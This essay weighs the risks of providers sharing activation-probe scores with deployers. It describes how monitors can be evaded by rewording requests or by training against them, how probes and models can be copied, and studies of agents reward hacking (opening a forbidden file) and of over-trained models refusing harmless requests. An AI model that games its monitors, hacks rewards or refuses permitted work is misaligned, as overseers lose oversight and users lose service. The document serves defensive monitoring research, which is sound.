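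The provider therefore has to measure how strongly the scores are correlated, even if it has chosen perpendicular directions. If the correlation is r, a straight-line prediction from one score accounts for r² of the variation in the other, which is 9% for a correlation of 0.3 and 81% for a correlation of 0.9. The provider should measure this on disguised misuse requests as well as ordinary traffic, because two scores that are uncorrelated in banking questions might be correlated in requests for malware.

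Some scores are much riskier to share than others. A score for high-stakes conversations could be close to a misuse score, since both probes might well respond to words such as "emergency", while a hallucination score would probably reveal much less. Withholding the misuse score would not work at all if deployers could supply their own probes, because a deployer could train one on examples of misuse and build its own version of the score.

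A provider can rely less on shared activations by adding a monitor that reads the text. But in Google's combination of a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, requests that the probe rates as clearly harmless never reach Flash, so someone who could lower the probe's score far enough would avoid both checks.

Running both monitors on every request would close that gap but cost much more. The probe missed 42% of requests disguised as stories, and Flash missed 21%. About 9% would get past both monitors if their mistakes were independent, and 21% if Flash missed only requests that the probe also missed. Blocking whatever either monitor flagged would also stop between 14% and 21% of innocent security questions, since Flash alone wrongly flagged 14% of them.

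## Training or selecting a model against its monitor

A deployer can lower the monitor's scores across a whole product by changing its agent until the monitor raises fewer alarms, whereas someone who rewords a forbidden request lowers the score of only one message. Deployers often do this with good intentions, but fewer alarms may mean either that the agent behaves better or only that the monitor has become worse at detecting bad behaviour.

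### Why a good score makes a poor target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) reports an example with a single probe. The researchers used a half-billion-parameter model that played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. A linear probe predicted, with an AUROC of 0.98, whether the model's answers were right. When the probe picked one of 16 answers from the model, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the researchers then used the probe's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce highly scored answers more often, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points.

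An accurate probe makes few mistakes on the answers a model normally writes, but training changes those answers and reinforces anything that raises the probe's score, including features unrelated to correctness. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared real monitors with artificial ones that made mistakes at random. Artificial monitors that were right only 70% of the time prevented reward hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, presumably because random mistakes have no pattern for training to reinforce. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work once a model is trained against it.

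Experiments have found that models trained against internal monitors can learn to escape them.

### How deployers can put pressure on a monitor

A deployer might deliberately train a model against its monitor. Suppose a bank's AI sales agent earns the bank more when it misleads clients, and a regulator checks how many alarms the monitor raises. If the bank can fine-tune the agent, training a private version on its own examples, it could reward low monitor scores and leave the sales tactics unchanged.

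Far more often, I'd guess, a team will do this without intending any harm. It might try 20 prompts and keep the one with the fewest alarms. Some of the apparent improvement will be luck. If all 20 prompts are equally good and average 59 alarms per 1,000 runs, the lowest count will be about 45. Running the winning prompt again would show whether its low count was luck, but not whether the prompt makes misbehaviour harder to detect.

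Selection alone can raise a score without improving anything else. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) used features from a sparse autoencoder to choose between a robot's possible actions. The chosen actions had much higher internal scores than randomly chosen ones, but the robot was no more successful at its tasks.

Filtering training data by probe score, as a distiller might, has a similar effect. The filtered data contains less misbehaviour, but the probe missed whatever remains, so a model trained on it will probably learn the kind of misbehaviour the probe is worst at detecting.

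An agent might also see its own score, for instance if a developer feeds alarms back to it so that it can correct itself. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave Llama and Qwen models example sentences labelled according to the activations they produced. With enough examples, the models could partly predict the labels of new sentences and partly shift their own activations. The researchers had told the models to do this, and it worked for only some directions in activation space, but a developer should still be wary of giving an agent a running score for deception.

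Feedback about mistakes the agent has no reason to hide can be useful. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary of the hallucination research described below, reports that inserting corrections wherever a probe detected a made-up fact reduced later hallucinations by about 25%, even without training the model.

### Why 29 alarms might be no better than 59

Suppose the bank tests its agent on 1,000 runs, and the agent misbehaves in 50 of them. The probe catches 40 of those 50 (80%) and wrongly flags 19 of the other 950 (2%), giving 59 alarms. The bank then rewrites the prompt, repeats the test and gets 29 alarms.

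If the probe works as well as before, the number of misbehaving runs, x, must satisfy

0.8x + 0.02(1,000 − x) = 29

which gives x = 11.5, or about 12. But 29 is also what the bank would see if 50 runs still misbehaved and the probe now caught only 20% of them.

| | Old prompt | New prompt, better behaviour | New prompt, worse detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that misbehave | 50 | About 12 | 50 |
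| Caught by the probe | 40 | 9 | 10 |
| False alarms | 19 | 20 | 19 |
| **Total alarms** | **59** | **29** | **29** |
| Missed by the probe | 10 | 2 or 3 | 40 |

The two cases differ in the runs that set off no alarm, which nobody would normally read. Reading the 29 alarms wouldn't show which case applies, because nine or ten of them would be real in both.

So the bank should pick 200 of the 1,000 runs at random and have people check them without seeing the scores. They would find about two misbehaving runs if behaviour improved and ten if it didn't. If the bank concludes that behaviour improved whenever they find five or fewer, it will be wrong less than 5% of the time in either case. It could also sample only the 971 runs without an alarm. A sample of 100 would contain about four misbehaving runs if detection got worse, and usually none if behaviour improved.

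The actual figures may lie in between. With 25 misbehaving runs and a 40% detection rate, the bank would again get about 29 alarms. It would need a larger sample to estimate the rate well.

Sampling takes a lot of time when misbehaviour is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 misleads a client, finding ten means reading about 10,000 conversations, which takes 500 hours at three minutes each. The bank could instead build test tasks in which the agent can misbehave only by doing something the software records, such as opening a forbidden file. These tests take much less time to check, though an agent might behave differently if it recognises a test.

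### Using internal signals as rewards

Some researchers deliberately train on internal signals and report good results. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to make up fewer facts. Checking every claim with a larger model and a web search would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 training steps. They instead trained probes to imitate those checks and spent about $3,800.

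One pair of probes found doubtful claims in the model's answers. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each claim, and another pair of probes graded its retractions and corrections. The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that came from the trained model making fewer mistakes by itself. Another 35 came from placing corrections in the text, which helped the model avoid follow-on errors, and 13 from the corrections themselves. The model made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so it hadn't simply become vaguer.

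Two precautions probably mattered. The researchers ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could earn a higher reward only by changing its text. They also never trained against the probes used to find doubtful claims. Those probes still worked after training, when 85% of the claims they flagged were hallucinations and they detected 56% of all hallucinations. Prasad and colleagues warn that the model might learn to evade the probes with more training.

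Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, applied the idea to reward hacking. Their agent played a version of Countdown in which the exact target was in a file it had been told not to open. Ordinary training raised the share of runs that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted an internal score for cheating from the reward, the agent nearly stopped opening the file and solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. Subtracting a score for a random direction had no such effect. The good behaviour also carried over to chess puzzles that the agent had not trained on.

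The probe's accuracy depended heavily on how training used its score. When the score only affected the reward, the original probe still recognised forbidden actions with 87% to 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When training could also adjust the model's activations directly through the probe, accuracy fell to 57%. A newly trained probe reached 97% to 98% accuracy in every case, so the information was still in the activations.

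In one experiment on harmful requests, training Mistral-7B on an internal score reduced the harmfulness of its answers from 0.70 to 0.01 on a standard test, but the model also refused more harmless requests. With much longer training, it produced moralising lectures and repeated refusals, which were useless but scored as harmless.

Both of these studies come from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has an interest in the method. Wong and colleagues, who include two researchers from Google DeepMind, are less optimistic. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks that rewarded rigged tests, sycophancy and invented facts. Simple penalties from a probe or a language model failed to prevent reward hacking in most of their coding runs. Light penalties had too little effect, and heavy ones made the model more likely to learn to evade the monitor.

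When the researchers lowered the alarm threshold, used easier problems and made other changes, their monitors reduced sycophancy to the level of a model that had never been rewarded for it. On invented facts, the best language-model monitor worked very well, but the best probe helped only slightly. No method they tried removed reward hacking entirely without some loss of performance.

Both groups' results also suggest caution about filtering. Wong and colleagues' probe kept working when they dropped flagged runs from training, but some models still learned cheats that the probe had missed from the start. In Fel and colleagues' Countdown experiment, removing every run that opened the file prevented cheating in only one of three attempts.

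*PAIR* (2026) found that once an agent has made a mistake in a long task, a probe meant to measure correctness may instead measure whether the next step agrees with what the agent already believes. Rewarding the agent for a high score would then discourage it from correcting itself. The proposed remedy adjusts the score based on which earlier tokens the model attends to.

### The argument over held-out monitors

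The main objection to training on internal signals is that the developer can no longer rely on them to check the result. In a reply to *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a 2026 essay, one critic argues that a developer who trains only on behaviour can still look for trouble in the model's reasoning, and then in its activations. If the developer trains on the activations too, finding no warning signs could mean either that the model is well behaved or that the signs have moved to where the developer can't detect them.

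The essay responds that there are many kinds of internal signals, and damage to one kind of probe may leave others intact. It also points out that all training uses an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, so nobody should rule out internal signals without evidence against them. These arguments seem reasonable for research on small models, where a failure teaches something and harms nobody, but they are much weaker as a case for using the method on a model that millions of people will rely on.

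Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and a different set for testing. Training needs tools that use little compute, while a test before release can use slow and thorough ones. The company acknowledges that the proposal is hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used it on a frontier model. It also concedes that many current tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent information, which limits how different the two sets can be.

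Evidence suggests that this limit matters, at least for monitors that read text. When Wong and colleagues trained a model against one language-model judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%. Keeping a monitor out of training therefore isn't enough, and it also has to be a different kind of monitor from the one used in training.

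Developers also disagree about updating a probe while training continues. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a fixed probe's score can fall while the bad behaviour persists, which is a reason to keep updating the probe. The essay's author worries that repeated updates would eventually produce a model that no probe can read. In their harmfulness experiment, Fel and colleagues trained models against a linear probe that they refitted at every update, and a new linear probe still worked afterwards. This result is mildly reassuring, but it comes from one run on each of two small models.

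### Who can do the most damage

A deployer without fine-tuning access can't change the model's weights. It can only select from behaviour the model already produces, by choosing between prompts, model versions or several replies to the same question. Choosing one of 20 prompts applies little optimisation pressure compared with reinforcement learning. The coding runs in Wong and colleagues' experiment scored 256 answers at each of 400 steps, 102,400 in total, and changed the weights after every step.

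A deployer with fine-tuning access can do much more to weaken a monitor than one without it, but the damage stays mostly within its own version of the model. If the provider trains the main model against a probe, every deployer's alarms may become less reliable, and deployers would see only a drop in alarms, which they would welcome. The provider could do this without sharing scores, but sharing them gives it a new motive, because deployers who compare models by alarm count will favor the provider with the lowest count.

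### Keeping the monitor useful

The private second probe that helps against copying can also serve as a held-out monitor if the provider runs it on a sample of each deployer's traffic. If, for example, the shared probe's alarms fall from 59 to 29 while the held-out probe's alarms stay at 60, someone should read a random sample of that traffic. Agreement between the two probes would be weaker evidence that the shared probe still works, since one change could make both miss the same behavior. The provider also has to keep the held-out probe away from its own training teams, including the people who choose which model version to release.

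A monitor needs retesting after its model is fine-tuned, even if nobody trained the model against it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small models and tested them after routine model updates without retraining them. After fine-tuning, 43% to 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05 of AUROC, depending on the fine-tuning method. After quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money, only 1% to 3% did. Probes for private information degraded most and probes for refusals least.

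In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 more training steps, so a provider can't assume that a probe will keep working after further training. Tsatsos's results showed that some probes are less fragile.

Repair can be cheap. Duan fixed all 111 degraded cases chosen for repair by realigning the updated model's activations with the original's, without any new labelled examples. Fel and colleagues suggest a sequence of checks that would help a provider decide what to repair:

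1. Run the original probe unchanged.
2. Train a new linear probe at the same layer.
3. Try a more complex probe there.
4. Try another layer.
5. Have a separate model read the text.

If only the first check fails, a new probe is enough, but if only the last check works, the provider should stop selling scores from that probe.

Contracts can cover some of what tests would miss. The provider could forbid deployers from using scores as training rewards or to filter training data without its permission, and require them to check a random sample before claiming that a drop in alarms means better behaviour. In return, the provider should tell deployers whenever it has trained a model against a probe whose scores it sells, and give them new test results after each update. These terms should not discourage deployers from acting on alarms. They can still pause a suspicious run or fix a task that encourages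 cheating, as Goodfire recommends, without turning the score into a target.

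## Limiting what each signal gives away

Contract terms restrain only the deployers that intend to keep them. To guard against the others, the provider can make the signal itself less useful, for example by sending an alarm instead of a score or by adding noise. Every such limit also makes the signal less useful to honest deployers, and adding noise can easily hurt them more than it hurts an attacker.

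### Alarms, conversation scores and delay

Sending alarms instead of scores helps most against someone who keeps rewording a forbidden request, because they can no longer see whether a new wording came closer to avoiding detection. Tramèr and colleagues' results suggest that it also makes copying a linear probe take about 20 times as many queries. However, deployers like the bank lose control over the threshold.

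The bank could regain some of that control if the provider let it choose its own threshold and change it once a month. An attacker with the same right could find one conversation's 8-bit score in eight months by halving the remaining range each time. Finding the scores of a large collection of conversations would take far longer, because they all get the same threshold in any given month. Testing all 255 boundaries between the 256 possible scores would take 21 years, but 255 accounts with different thresholds could do it in a day. Offering every deployer the same three thresholds would be safer, because pooled accounts could then learn only which of four bands a score falls into.

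Returning one score per conversation instead of one per token makes probes on public models harder to copy. The theoretical minimum cost of copying one rises from nine cents to $82. A single score also stops an attacker from matching candidate words against the scores of hidden tokens. But the bank's staff no longer learn which passage caused the score, and an agent that works for an hour is scored only after it finishes. One score per consequential action, such as a payment, seems a reasonable compromise. The bank can still hold the payment, and a task with 20 such actions yields 20 scores instead of thousands.

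A conversation score can reveal each token's score if the provider scores prompts and returns a plain average. An attacker can add one token at a time and calculate its score from the change in the average. If the average is 0.3 over the first two tokens and 0.4 over the first three, the third token's score is 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Rounding makes this method unreliable for longer texts. With 256 levels, each average can be off by 0.002, so the calculated score of the hundredth token can be off by as much as 0.4.

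Delaying scores hinders only attackers who need one result before they can choose the next query. Someone copying a probe or collecting training data can send every query at once and wait for the results. Rewording a request to evade detection is harder to do in one batch, because the effect of one change depends on the others, so a one-day delay might turn an afternoon's work into weeks. The same delay would make a score useless for stopping a payment, but it wouldn't affect a deployer that reviews a sample of conversations every week.

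### How many digits a score needs

Rounding scores hinders anyone who learns from small differences between them, including someone solving for a probe's weights. Some of the digits removed are unstable, and an honest deployer loses nothing without them.

A computer rounds its results at each step of a long calculation, and a server may order the steps differently when it processes more requests together. The same text can therefore produce slightly different activations when the server is busy. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how this affects 768 probes for spam and film-review sentiment on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri varied the number of requests processed together and the numerical format.

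In bfloat16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run models, changing the number of requests typically moved the activations by about 1% but changed only 0.14% of the probes' yes-or-no verdicts on prompts. On generated text, 2.8% of verdicts across all settings had changed by the twentieth token, mainly because rounding had led the model to write something else. Where two runs produced the same text, 0.15% of verdicts changed, compared with 12.9% where the text differed. The 12.9% figure does not justify coarser rounding, because it comes from comparing verdicts on different replies.

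Khatri reported how many verdicts changed but not how far the scores moved, which can only be estimated roughly. A verdict changes when its score crosses the threshold. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a 0.14% rate of change would mean that they moved by about 0.0014 on average. Real scores cluster near 0 and 1, so fewer lie near the threshold, and those must have moved further to produce the same number of changes. If a tenth as many were near the threshold, they would have moved by 0.014 on average. The third decimal place is therefore probably unstable for a model that runs in bfloat16, and rounding to two places should lose little useful information. This would not be true of every system, since with 32-bit numbers none of 201,960 verdicts changed when only the number of requests varied.

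Random variation in a signal from run to run doesn't protect the provider by itself, because an attacker can average it out. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* shows that averaging log-probabilities that vary in this way can still reveal small changes to a model.

Two decimal places may still be too few at the top of the scale, where a deployer looking for rare misbehaviour sets its threshold. If 1,000 of the bank's conversations in a day round to 1.00, the bank can flag all of them or none, but not just the highest 50. A provider could solve this by choosing boundaries that harmless conversations exceed at set rates, for instance 10%, 3%, 1%, 0.3%, 0.1%, 0.03% and 0.01% of the time. Those seven boundaries make eight levels, or 3 bits, and would serve the bank better than 101 evenly spaced values. The rates would come from the provider's general traffic, so the bank would still have to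 check them against its own traffic. Someone trying to lower a very high score would also see progress each of the seven times it dropped a level.

### Fixed probes and a cap on their number

Restricting deployers to probes designed by the provider probably improves security more than any other limit. Without their own probes, deployers can't read out activations, recover hidden text from them, or rebuild a misuse score the provider has withheld. By the rank argument, 20 fixed linear scores can't reveal even the model's width.

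The drawback is that a hospital with its own definition of a dangerous answer has to use the provider's. The provider could train a probe on the hospital's labelled examples, but each custom probe exposes another direction. Users can pool scores from different accounts, so a cap has to count every direction the provider has ever exposed to any customer.

Some deployers could get the monitoring they need by combining fixed scores. A hospital might ask for an alarm when a medical-advice score is above 0.8 and a hallucination score is above 0.5. If the provider evaluates the rule and returns only the result, the hospital can tailor its monitoring without adding any new directions. An attacker could work out the underlying scores by repeatedly changing the rule's thresholds, but would still be limited to the same 20 probes.

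A cap does almost nothing against someone rewording requests or copying a probe, since a single score is enough for either.

### Adding noise

*Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding random noise to the scores a classifier returns, and calculates how much effort an attacker needs to remove it. The paper's classifiers choose between several options, such as the answers A to D in an exam, by scoring each one. The noise is a separate random number for each score, drawn from a bell curve with variance σ².

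The same noise can ruin one model and hardly affect another, because some models produce scores that are much further apart. Wang and colleagues therefore measure the gap between the highest and second-highest scores on many test questions, take the median gap S, and define the noise level as

v = σ² / S²

At v = 1, the noise has the same standard deviation as the typical gap, so it often changes which option comes first. As v increases, accuracy falls along a similar S-shaped curve for every model tested. Fitting the curve to each model made it possible to choose an accuracy in advance and come within about 1% of it on average, across more than 30 combinations of model and dataset.

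An attacker can fight the noise by sending the same input M times and averaging the results. The average of M independent readings has a variance of σ²/M, and Wang and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the readings has a smaller worst-case error. If the attacker can tolerate a remaining noise level of v_use, they need

M ≥ v / v_use

For v = 1 and v_use = 0.05, this takes 1/0.05 = 20 queries. At one cent per query, a usable score costs 20 cents instead of one.

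If the provider adds random noise to a score, an attacker can send the same input many times and average the results to remove it. The provider can prevent this by computing the noise from the input itself. If the true score is 3.0 and the noise for that input is +0.8, every repetition returns 3.8, so the average is also 3.8. The formula for the noise has to stay secret, or the attacker could calculate the noise and subtract it. The noise also must not depend on the account, or the attacker could send the input once from each of 20 accounts and average the results.

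Wang and colleagues tested both versions on a picture classifier, with noise that reduced its accuracy to three quarters of the original. With new noise for every query, a copy trained on one query per picture reached 50.0% accuracy. With 16 queries per picture it reached 60.4%, almost the same as the 60.5% of a copy trained on clean scores. With fixed noise for each picture, 16 queries gave only 50.3%. An attacker could still average the scores from slightly altered versions of each picture, but that takes more work.

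The bound applies only to recovering the score for one input, and someone copying a model doesn't need any single score to be right. Training on many inputs cancels much of the noise, because the noise raises some scores and lowers others. In another of the image experiments, noise reduced the original model's accuracy from 64.0% to 47.2%, but copies trained on the noisy scores reached 49.3% to 51.5%.

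A linear probe on a public model is even more exposed. An attacker can estimate its weights by least squares, which chooses the weights with the smallest total squared error. With d weights and N different inputs, the average squared error of the copied scores is about σ²·d/N, where σ² is the variance of the added noise. If σ² is 1 and the probe has 8,192 weights, reducing this error to 0.05 takes N = 20 × 8,192, or about 164,000 conversations. That many conversations would cost $1,640, and the bank's agent handles them in two days. Adding the same noise each time an input repeats would not help, because every conversation is new.

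Noise worked better in a test with language models. Wang and colleagues trained three small Qwen models on a larger one's scores for 12,042 exam questions. Training on scores without noise improved the small models by 7.0, 3.1 and 3.6 percentage points. With noise at the three-quarters setting, the smallest model gained 2.3 points and the other two gained nothing.

### What noise would do to a probe score

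The averaging bound applies to any number with bell-curve noise, including a probe score, if the provider adds the noise before rounding. The rule for choosing the amount of noise is harder to apply to a single deception score, which has no runner-up and so no gap S to measure. The distance between typical honest and deceptive scores might work instead, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

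Accuracy is also a poor measure of a monitor that looks for rare events. Suppose the scores of the bank's harmless conversations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of misleading ones follow the same curve shifted higher. As before, the probe catches 43% of misleading conversations with a 1% false-alarm rate. The table shows how noise would affect the bank's monitoring, and how many readings an attacker would need to reduce the noise variance to 0.05 if each reading had new noise.

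| | No noise | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms if the threshold stays the same | 1% | 1.9% | 5% |
| Misleading conversations caught, with false alarms held at 1% | 43% | 34% | 21% |
| Readings an attacker needs for each score | 1 | 5 | 20 |

With the larger amount of noise, the bank catches half as many misleading conversations, and the attacker pays an extra 19 cents per score. Fixed noise would stop the attacker from averaging it out, but the bank could no longer take a second reading of a worrying conversation.

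Noise does much less harm when the deployer only wants averages. Averaging over 1,000 conversations shrinks noise of 1 to about 0.03, so the bank could still compare two versions of its agent. The provider could also base the alarm on the true score and add noise only to the number it sends with the alarm. Someone rewording a request would then find the number hard to use, because a new wording may look better only by chance.

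Wang and colleagues intend the noise for accounts that the provider already suspects, so honest customers would normally get clean scores. They argue that providers can flag accounts more readily if a mistaken flag only makes the results less accurate instead of closing the account. But they warn against using noise in safety-critical deployments. That would rule out noise for many of the hospitals and banks that have the best reasons to want a deception score.

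### Making extra accounts less useful

Distillers spread their queries over many accounts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai et al., 2026) proposes a way to make those accounts less useful to them without changing the quality of any reply. A model chooses its tokens using random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. The method derives the seed from the subject of the query and the number of times the account has asked about it. Each account gets a new seed every time, so its replies vary as usual. But two accounts that ask the same question for the first time get the same seed, and so the same reply.

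The analysis covers a simplified case without prompts, in which a distiller sends T queries from each of K accounts. Normally, the gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new data shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). With shared seeds, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, so the distiller does no better than with a single account. For 100 accounts with 100 queries each, 1/√(KT) is 0.01 and 1/√T is 0.1.

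The effect should be weaker when the accounts ask different questions, because the same random numbers then lead to different replies. Diao and colleagues still report that student models trained on a large Qwen model's replies did substantially worse at maths and coding. The method does not harm a user with one account, but a company that uses several to collect varied replies would get duplicates.

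A probe score involves no random choice, so shared seeds don't reduce what the score reveals about a given text. They would only reduce how many different replies a distiller could collect scores for.

### How log-probabilities became scarcer

Google and OpenAI have already placed such limits on log-probabilities. In a blog post about their attack on the last layer, Carlini and colleagues write that they notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI did so on March 3, 2024. Both restricted how customers could combine log-probabilities with logit bias, a setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so the attack didn't work on its models.

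After the change, OpenAI's customers could still use the logit bias to steer the model's choice of words, but the bias no longer affected the log-probabilities they received. Carlini and colleagues found the attack about ten times cheaper with both the bias and log-probabilities than with the bias alone, so the change would have raised their $2,000 estimate for extracting the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to around $20,000. The change also broke some legitimate software. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer who had been using the bias to make the returned log-probabilities cover only certain tokens asks how to work around the change.

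In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues found another leak, which reveals the number format of a model's logits from a single API call. Every log-probability in a response is a logit minus the same unknown constant, and a low-precision format can store only certain values. Suppose a format can store only multiples of 0.5, and the log-probabilities are −0.3, −0.8 and −2.3. Adding 0.3 to each gives 0, −0.5 and −2.0, all of which the format can store, so the logits probably came from that format. With 20 real log-probabilities, such a match is extremely unlikely to happen by chance.

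This method indicated that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used bfloat16. An attacker gains little from knowing this, but an honest customer could use it to notice if the provider switched to a lower-precision format. A blog post on the same work, *precision extraction*, notes that adding random noise to the log-probabilities defeats the method completely.

Other leaks are more serious. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* describes how to recover a hidden prompt from the probabilities at several successive steps of a reply. To counter their rounding attack, Chen and Gong propose subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the customer's bias. In their controlled tests, this removed the leak without changing which tokens the model chose.

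The blog post says that log-probabilities disappeared from the leading models because of known leaks of this kind. OpenAI's error message, which a developer quotes in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, says only that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". OpenAI still offers logit bias on some models, with values from −100 to 100.

A provider that adds activation signals should test them together with every other feature it offers. For example, it might score only the model's own replies, so that customers cannot submit text of their choosing for scoring. But a customer who can set a strong enough logit bias can dictate the reply token by token and get a score for it. The simplest fix is to return no score when a request uses logit bias.

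### Watching the traffic

A provider can also look for attacks in the queries it receives. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare 1,500 incoming queries at a time with normal queries from the past. They turn each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measure the similarity of two lists on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculate

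D = (average similarity among new queries) + (average among old queries) − 2 × (average between new and old)

If the new queries resemble the old ones, the three averages are about equal and D is close to 0. If the averages are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, D is 0.4. Liu and colleagues set the alarm threshold by comparing samples of normal traffic with each other, so they need no examples of attacks.

In tests on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones, the detector raised an alarm for 0.3% of harmless batches and for every batch that consisted entirely of attack queries. It caught 93.7% of batches in which 10% of the queries were attacks, and 59.0% of those in which 5% were. A provider with a million queries a day would have about two false alarms daily, which a small team could investigate.

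This kind of test works less well on real traffic, because ordinary users' interests change from week to week. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tried a test of this kind on 24 weeks of real chatbot conversations, with a threshold meant to allow 1% false alarms. The test raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks and caught 60% of the campaigns that used generated maths problems.

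Khilar then designed detectors that look for groups of accounts whose queries shift in the same direction, and tested three of them on data from 17 later weeks. The simulated campaign used 50 accounts, none busier than a typical user's. For comparison, Khilar simulated a harmless customer testing the model on a standard set of maths problems. The table shows how often each detector raised an alarm.

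| Traffic during the week | Two-scale detector | Hollowed detector | Multi-outlier detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users only | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Distillation through 50 accounts | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Harmless testing through 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Harmless testing through 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

A false-alarm rate of 2% a week is very good, at about one false alarm a year. But the detectors mostly couldn't distinguish a distiller from a customer running a test. Khilar attributes this to ordinary users also acting together, as when hundreds of students have the same homework. A campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most unusual group of ordinary users that week. Alarms are therefore better used to prompt someone to review the accounts than to close them automatically.

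The campaigns in these tests were also unrealistically large relative to the surrounding traffic. The 50 attacker accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts observed, but would be only 0.05% of the accounts at a provider with 100,000 active accounts. When attackers made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low.

Monitoring may still reduce what an attacker gains. In Khilar's experiments, a small student model (360 million parameters) improved by 10.4 percentage points on a maths test after training on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from an easily detected campaign. The most effective campaign that escaped every detector produced a gain of 4.4 points, or 42% as much. These results come from one student model and one test, so the proportion could be quite different with other models or tests.

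Resellers are the hardest case. Khilar cites an Anthropic report of an operation that forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its customers through 5,380 accounts in ten days, about six per account per day. If the forwarded requests are identical to ordinary users' requests, no detector that uses only the queries can distinguish them.

The easiest abuse of activation signals to notice is repetition within one account, such as sending the same conversation 20 times to average out noise, or sending hundreds of slightly different versions of one request. Monitoring would not reveal someone copying a linear probe on a public model, because ordinary conversations are enough to do it.

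## Who gets access and on what terms

A provider often can't recognise an attacker from the queries alone, but it can choose which customers receive a signal and what they must agree to first. AI companies have done this with outside safety evaluators, some of whom now work in the companies' offices. Those arrangements depend on the company knowing everyone involved, which is much harder with thousands of deployers.

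### Structured access

Structured access means letting outsiders run certain analyses on a model while its weights stay on machines they don't control. For example, an evaluator might ask for the average activation at layer 40 over 500 prompts and get back one list of numbers.

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access for evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the level above it in the table.

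| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Standard in the EU's code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Access Level 1 | Query it before release, read its full reasoning, switch off safety classifiers, and test versions without harmlessness training | Best practice |
| Access Level 2 | Fine-tune it, change how it picks tokens, and see log-probabilities and classifier responses | State of the art |
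| Access Level 3 | Read and change activations, fine-tune it towards any objective, and test the classifiers separately | More innovative |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it, and Charnock and colleagues matched the access levels to the standards based on their own interpretation. Evaluators would get at least 20 business days at the first two levels and longer at the third.

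Activations are hard to place in this scheme. Charnock and colleagues put observing activations in the middle group when they sort types of access by depth, alongside log-probabilities, but they leave activations out of Access Level 2 and include them only in Access Level 3. In January 2026 they wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried such deep access on a closed model.

The levels also don't rank signals by how dangerous they would be if customers had them. Providers sold ordinary customers log-probabilities, an Access Level 2 signal, for years, but withhold the raw reasoning that evaluators get at Access Level 1. A fixed probe score most resembles a classifier response. Deployer-supplied probes belong in Access Level 3 because a deployer can use them to read out the activations.

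Charnock and colleagues name several risks of giving evaluators access. An evaluator could work out a model's width from log-probabilities, or recover some of its parameters from activations and gradients. Someone who reviews several AI companies might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. A malicious evaluator could use a model that lacks harmlessness training to plan a cyberattack. Supervising evaluators also takes up the company's staff time.

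Companies can probably manage most of the security risks of giving deployers access to activation signals by using methods from other industries, such as staff screening, confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and records of who opened which file. Another recommended method is least privilege, which means giving each person only the access their job requires.

### Why the same rules don't suit deployers

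If each outside organisation has a 1% chance per year of leaking what it receives, through theft, carelessness or dishonesty, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 4% with four evaluators and 98% with 400 deployers (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰). The 1% is invented, but a provider with hundreds of recipients should assume that some of them will leak, and choose signals that do limited harm when leaked.

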